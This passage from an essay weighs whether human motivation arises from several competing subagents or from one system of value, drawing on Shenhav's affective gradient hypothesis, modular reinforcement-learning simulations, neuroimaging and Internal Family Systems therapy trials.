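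A conflict is more likely with some forms of externalism, the view that people can have reasons that don't depend on their existing motives. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe externalists who think that reflecting on such reasons can create new motives because people have a basic disposition to respond to reasons. If "basic" means that nothing simpler explains this disposition, then this account again gives the runner a homunculus, a part that recognises what is worth wanting and starts to want it.

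But the disposition might have a simpler explanation. Perhaps when the runner was a child, adults praised her whenever she changed her mind for a good reason, and she learned to value acting on good reasons for its own sake. A convincing argument for racing could then make her want to race, even if it appealed to nothing else she cared about. A Humean would point out that she already had one relevant desire, to do what she had good reason to do.

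## Does the evidence favour many subagents or one system of value?

The adults who praised the runner for changing her mind may have given her a small subagent devoted to good reasons, or may just have made good reasons feel rewarding. Nearly every mechanism covered so far can be described either way, and the choice matters only if the two descriptions lead to different predictions.

On the many-learners hypothesis, a person contains several learners that compete to control the person's behaviour. Each has its own measure of success and learns only from how well things go by that measure. On the one-system hypothesis, a single system learns many associations between situations, actions and feelings, and weighs them all on one scale.

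Suppose the runner races on her mother's birthday. The race is worth +6 to her, but hurting her mother is worth −8. If she has one learner for racing and another for family, the learning rule described earlier, with a learning rate of 0.5 and values that start at zero, gives racing a value of +3 in the first and −4 in the second, which add up to −1. A single learner that records only the overall result, −2, also ends up at −1. But suppose there is another race while her parents are on holiday. The family learner now predicts no harm, leaving the racing learner's +3, so she races. With the single learner, racing still has a value of −1, so she stays at home.

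That single learner is crude, however. If it had stored the pleasure of racing and the pain of hurting her mother as separate associations, it would also have sent her to the race. So it helps to ask separately whether different parts of a person learn from different measures of success, and whether the results are compared on one scale when the person acts. A person could have many learners and still compare their results on a single scale.

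### An agent with four needs

The best-developed case for separate learners comes from simulations. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2023) trained artificial agents to keep several bodily variables at healthy levels. Some agents were modular, with a subagent for each need, and others were single learners with one combined measure of success. The modular agents explored without being instructed to, coped better when their surroundings changed, and continued to do well as the number of needs grew.

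Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) described an earlier, smaller version in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. The agent moves around a grid that contains four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. It can see the squares around it and its own internal level of each resource. Each level starts at 0.5, has a target of 5, and drops by 0.004 at every step. If the agent stays where one resource is plentiful, that level rises while the other three fall. The agent has a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

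The single learner gets a reward whenever it reduces a combined measure of need,

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

where each d is the distance of one level from its ideal. The modular agent has four learners that receive the same information as the single learner, but each gets a reward only for reducing d² for its own need. Each learner gives a value to each of the four possible moves. The agent adds up the four values for each move and makes the one with the highest total.

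A learner that always makes the move that looks best may never discover a better one, so designers usually make it move at random for a while first. The single learner did better the longer this period lasted, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent did at least as well as the best single learners when only about one in a hundred of its moves was random.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modular agent explores because different needs control it at different times. When it is short of water, the values from the water learner dominate and the agent moves towards water. The food learner also learns how much food there is along the way. Something similar may have happened to the runner, whose wish for company led her up hills she would never have chosen if she were only trying to manage her weight.

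The modular agent was also more robust to a shock. Halfway through the agent's life, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20, far above any value it had encountered. This disrupted the single learner's other three levels, which did not clearly recover. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, even though all its learners still received the abnormal reading.

This comparison changed the reward as well as the number of learners, though. Suppose one level is 4 below its ideal, another is 1 below, and the other two are perfect. Under the combined measure, raising the first level by 1 earns about 7 points, while raising the second by 1 earns only 0.03, because the larger shortage dominates the measure. The separate learners would earn 7 and 1 for the same changes. Some of the modular agent's advantage may therefore have come from a reward that gave more weight to small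 shortages. On the other hand, the researchers chose the discount factor, which controls how much later rewards count, to suit the single learner best, and used the same value for the modular agent.

These results support giving each subagent its own measure of success, but not its own scale. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of such models, describes the 2023 subagents as competing when the agent selects an action. In the 2022 version, at least, this competition just means adding the subagents' scores, which works only if a point from the water learner counts as much as one from the food learner. The designers also supplied all four needs at the start, and the agent could not acquire a fifth.

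### Why evolution might allow conflict

One reason to doubt that people contain competing learners is that conflict between them seems wasteful. We might expect natural selection to have replaced them with a single system that works out the best thing to do.

Livnat and Pippenger (2006) proved in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents* that the best possible design for a decision-making system with limited resources can include "selfish" agents that conflict with one another, even though the system as a whole has one purpose.

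Suppose that an animal's best action depends on ten levels of hunger and ten levels of danger. A table with the best action for every combination needs 100 entries, but the animal's brain has room for only 20. The brain could use ten entries to set an urge to eat for each level of hunger and ten to set an urge to hide for each level of danger, and let the stronger urge win. The urges will conflict whenever the animal is hungry and hears a noise. Neither urge tracks the animal's chances of survival, but together they may keep it alive better than any other scheme that fits in 20 entries.

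Conflict can have other benefits too. Kurth-Nelson, Leibo and Guitart-Masip argue in a commentary that a diverse and changing pool of agents reduces proxy failure, a problem much like the value capture described earlier. For example, a subagent that cared about company might stop the runner from judging races only by her time.

Livnat and Pippenger's proof removes an objection to the many-learners hypothesis, but it shows only that a good brain *can* be made up of subagents. The two urges in the illustration could equally well be two strong associations in a single system.

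### Following anticipated feeling

The psychologist Amitai Shenhav, in *The affective gradient hypothesis* (2024), defends a version of the one-system hypothesis in which anticipated feeling is the only kind of value that drives motivated behaviour. Motivated behaviour here excludes reflexes and some habits. Shenhav calls these feelings "affect", a term that covers joy and terror as well as mild, almost neutral feelings, such as being fairly content with one's lunch.

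Every situation a person has in mind, whether happening, remembered or imagined, comes with a feeling. The feeling is more salient if the situation seems vivid, likely or close. Each available action makes some of these situations more likely and others less likely. People act in whatever way moves them towards better feelings and away from worse ones. The gradient in the hypothesis's name is the direction of improvement.

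Suppose the runner is on the sofa on a wet Tuesday, and the sofa is worth +2. A good race in October would feel like +10, and tonight's run would raise her chance of one from 40 to 45 per cent, so it contributes only 0.5. If that were all, she would stay where she is. But then she pictures telling the club that she skipped training, which would feel like −4. Going for the run would certainly prevent that, so it is now worth 4.5, and she looks for her shoes. (The hypothesis allows feelings to add up in this way but doesn't require it.)

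Shenhav thinks this solves what he calls the "homungoalus" problem. Early models of self-control included a controller that stepped in when someone got distracted, but didn't explain how it knew when to do so. In later models, the brain monitors errors and conflicts relative to the person's goal, but the goal itself is left unexplained. Someone writing a grant application could instead be eating, exercising or answering the phone, and a model has to explain why the application is the goal at that moment. For Shenhav, no separate process selects it. The person writes because missing the deadline would feel terrible, then goes to lunch because hunger has become more salient. The change of goal is an observer's description, made afterwards.

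This is compatible with goals in the sense used here. If the runner pictures an October race, works towards it and judges her training by it, the race is a represented outcome that guides what she does. Shenhav denies that it needs a further status as "the goal" to influence her.

Inner conflict doesn't require several selves either. In one of Shenhav's examples, someone would enjoy a dessert but feel bad if others judged them for gaining weight. On this view, whether they eat it depends on which feeling is stronger and more salient at the time, not on one part of them defeating another.

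### The cost of not doing something

Shenhav gave a talk on the hypothesis in March 2026, which the organiser wrote up (Hadi, 2026, *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)*). The most relevant evidence in it came from a study by one of Shenhav's students. People listed their goals for the coming day, what they expected to happen if they pursued each one or didn't complete it, and how good or bad each outcome would be. The expected unpleasantness of not completing a goal was a better predictor of whether they pursued it than the attractions of pursuing it.

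Shenhav also described "affective cliffs", thoughts of terrible outcomes that keep people on course without their noticing. Most people listening to a talk don't keep deciding to stay. But if a phone buzzes and one of them considers walking out mid-sentence, they immediately feel how awful that would be. Similarly, the runner may get through the tenth mile without any new desire to race, because dropping out in front of the club would be unbearable.

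The write-up gives no sample size or figures for the list study, so we can't tell how large the difference was. A list of goals for one day probably includes many chores, such as paying a bill, which people do mainly to avoid trouble, so the result might be weaker for something a person has recently come to love. Either way, the result doesn't count against subagents, because a manager subagent that dreads letting the club down would produce the same pattern.

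### Is it reinforcement learning under another name?

At the talk, Rosa Cao asked whether a reinforcement learning researcher could just say that the goal is to maximise affect. Shenhav partly agreed, but said that standard reinforcement learning assumes fixed goals and values worked out in advance, so someone would have to know beforehand every action that might ever matter. A person following a gradient needs only a few predicted outcomes and the feelings attached to them. Cao suggested that this just moves the problem from actions to outcomes. Shenhav answered that people only have to consider the outcomes that their present situation brings to mind.

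This reply distinguishes the hypothesis from only some kinds of reinforcement learning. Many learning programs also look a few steps ahead from their current state, and Byrnes's model, in which thoughts persist or vanish depending on their valence, is close to Shenhav's. If the hypothesis is a kind of reinforcement learning, it could still be true, but it would have to explain where the feelings come from, which such accounts usually leave unexplained.

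Cao also asked whether feelings can be right or wrong about anything. Shenhav thinks people can't be mistaken about how something feels now, and that when they mispredict future feelings, they have usually mispredicted the situation. For example, someone looking forward to a holiday may forget that they will still have to get the children dressed. Dickinson's watermelon is a counterexample, because he found the fruit where he expected and was surprised only by his reaction to it. Shenhav accepts that both kinds of mistake occur and claims only that mistakes about situations are more common than people assume.

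*A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect* (Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival theory, in which feelings are a by-product of pursuing goals. One simulated agent has feelings about dice only because it has the goal of throwing a six. Before it has a die, its affect is −5, the distance between its situation and the goal. Once it can throw, its one-in-six chance of success raises this to about −4.83, and throwing a six raises it to +1.

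The experiments with goal images seem to favour this order, because the image became rewarding after the instruction. Shenhav can reply that the students already expected to feel bad if they did the task poorly, and that the instruction only told them which image meant they were doing well. Neither theory explains how a new goal arises, because Hilpert and colleagues gave their agent its goal, and Shenhav lists how situations come to evoke feelings as an open question.

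### Do competing systems need an arbiter?

Shenhav's main argument against several systems of value is that the brain would need a way to settle their disagreements. Many psychologists distinguish a "hot" system, which reacts emotionally, from a "cold" one, which calculates. If the hot system favours the sofa and the cold one favours the run, something has to decide between them. If it does so by weighing up the two recommendations and picking the wiser one, it is a homunculus. Shenhav said that people can have many values, but that they must all share a single value code. Without one, the brain would need a homunculus or would have to meet conditions that are very hard to satisfy.

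But subagents can compete without anything having to judge the winner. In the basal ganglia model described earlier, bids inhibit one another until one is clearly ahead. Dulberg and colleagues' agent adds four numbers for each action and takes the action with the largest total. Even a model with an explicit coordinator can be mechanistic. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) describes a coordinator that divides limited resources among brain systems, each of which has private information about how much it needs. The coordinator needs a rule for dividing the resources, but no goals of the kind we are trying to explain.

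At the talk, Hadi asked whether a circuit that settles into one of several stable patterns could choose between goals in this way. Shenhav doubted it, because such a circuit would need a ready-made answer for every combination of goals and surroundings. That is a fair objection to a circuit that stores complete answers, but it doesn't apply when different parts work out their bids separately, which is why the animal with two urges needed 20 entries instead of 100.

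The 2024 article also weakens the argument. It says feelings don't have to be converted into a common currency, because each can influence the relevant actions directly and in parallel. If the fear of missing a deadline and the pleasure of lunch can compete this way, so could the outputs of two separate systems of value.

The argument does raise a real problem of calibration. Suppose one system bids between 0 and 10 and another between 0 and 1,000. The second will nearly always win, whatever is at stake. Something has to bring the bids into proportion, which puts them on a shared scale at the point where they are compared. Evolution could have done this for hunger and thirst over millions of years. A recently acquired subagent has no such history, so the many-learners hypothesis also has to explain how its bids came to be about the right size.

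### A common scale in the brain

Brain imaging seems to offer a more direct test. In a typical experiment, people in a scanner choose between things such as snacks and sums of money. Their choices show how much each snack is worth to them. If activity in some region is the same for a snack worth £2 as for £2 in cash, and rises with the value of both, the region seems to represent them on one scale. In a 2012 review, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher concluded that part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low behind the forehead, does this for many kinds of reward.

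Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, says that imaging has confirmed common-currency theories of how motives compete. The interests in Ainslie's theory are among the most agent-like parts in the literature, and they compete in that currency. So a common scale of value doesn't rule out subagents, whose bids could be compared on that scale.

The imaging evidence is also less precise than it sounds. The smallest region a typical scanner can distinguish contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so one group of them could respond to food and another to money. Shenhav suggests that signals that look like a comparison between options may instead reflect each option separately, or a person's sense of whether they are choosing correctly.

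Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, supports a common scale but points out that largely distinct brain networks process positive and negative valence. People can compare them and trade one off against the other, but the two don't lie on a single line with a neutral point in the middle. Carruthers also describes evidence that fear directly prepares a person to run or freeze, and that the bad feeling is a separate effect of the same appraisal. If so, the urge to run doesn't have to depend on the scale, which is a difficulty for the claim that feelings drive every motivated action.

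Other results fit Shenhav's view without testing it. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* (2025) found that the neural circuits that predicted people's behaviour also predicted how they felt. We would expect this whether the feelings caused the behaviour, resulted from it, or reflected what several learners had computed. Philosophers still disagree even about what makes a state positive or negative, according to the abstract of *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* (2026). Finding a brain area that tracks "value" therefore doesn't settle whether value is one thing.

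### What a successful therapy would show

If people contain managers, firefighters and exiles, a therapy that works with these parts should help them. A few small trials have tested one such therapy, Internal Family Systems. In a trial reported in 2013, Nancy Shadick and colleagues randomly assigned 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis to nine months of the therapy or to education about the disease. The therapy group improved more in overall pain and physical function. A year later, they still had an advantage in self-rated joint pain, depressive symptoms and self-compassion, but not in anxiety or disease activity.

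In a 2017 pilot study, Shelley Haddock and colleagues assigned 37 female students with depression to Internal Family Systems therapy or to a usual treatment, either cognitive behavioural therapy or interpersonal therapy. Both groups improved, with no significant difference in how much or how fast, but a trial this small could easily have missed a real difference. Hilary Hodgdon and colleagues later used Internal Family Systems to treat 17 adults who had post-traumatic stress disorder after several kinds of childhood trauma. A month after the treatment ended, 92 per cent of those assessed no longer met the criteria for the disorder. The study had no control group, so we don't know how many would have recovered without the treatment.

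Much larger trials with better results would show whether to recommend the therapy, but not that parts exist, because a therapy can work even if the theory behind it is wrong. The clients in these trials also spent hours with an attentive therapist, expected to get better, and calmly revisited painful memories. The critic of Sotala's account, who explains behaviour through learned fears and relief without parts, would expect all of that to help.

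A more informative trial would compare the therapy with a version that kept everything except the talk of parts. If the full version worked better, that would show that talking about parts helps. It wouldn't show that people are made of parts, because they may simply find it easier to be kind to "the part of me that drinks" than to themselves.

### What would tell them apart

Inner conflict is the oldest argument for a divided mind, and Plato used it. IAI's *You are both one self and many selves* asks whether being at war with oneself really shows that a person is more than one agent. It doesn't seem to, because the competing feelings Shenhav describes would be just as uncomfortable as competing subagents. The rats that suddenly wanted salt don't show which model is right either, because a separate learner devoted to salt would have had no more experience of needing it than a single learner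 that handled every goal.

It would be more useful to observe what happens when someone at the club hands out cake after hill sprints. If only a hunger learner learns from the cake, the sprints should become more attractive when the runner is hungry and no more attractive when she is full. If they become more attractive by the same amount whether she is hungry or full, that would count against separate learners. An increase only when she is hungry would be weaker evidence for separate learners, because a single system could also produce it by remembering that the reward was cake and taking her appetite into account.

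We could test for a common scale by slightly improving one of two options that a person finds hard to compare. Say she is torn between a long run and lunch with her parents, and the restaurant adds a free pudding. If both options are on one scale, even an unreliable one, the pudding should make her choose lunch a little more often. If the pudding never makes a difference and she always sticks with the plan she already has, she probably has a gap in her preferences like those in Wentworth's committees.

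The hypotheses can also both be partly true. *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, a forum post about the neuroscience of choice, describes three valuation systems that often disagree but all contribute to one final choice. Something like this currently fits the evidence best. Separate learners are plausible for bodily needs, since evolution could have given each need its own measure of success, and it is reasonable to think that their results are compared on a common scale. But none of the evidence shows that people develop a new learner for an acquired goal such as racing.

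If people grow new learners, the runner must have acquired a new measure of success as well as a new habit or feeling. Perhaps her finishing times became that measure, as the short tests might in Molinaro and Collins's model. Her goal could then outlast the feelings that produced it, because the new learner would still count a fast time as a success. On the one-system hypothesis, she only had to imagine racing and find that it felt good enough to act on. She could then acquire a goal in an afternoon, as her neighbour did, and lose it as soon as her feelings changed.

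To decide between the two hypotheses, we would need to follow a runner who no longer gets any pleasure or pride from racing and would feel no guilt or embarrassment about quitting. If she only keeps up her usual Tuesday run, habit explains it, and the result is consistent with one system of value. But if she still invents new ways to get faster, something in her is pursuing a goal that her feelings no longer support, which favours the subagent hypothesis.
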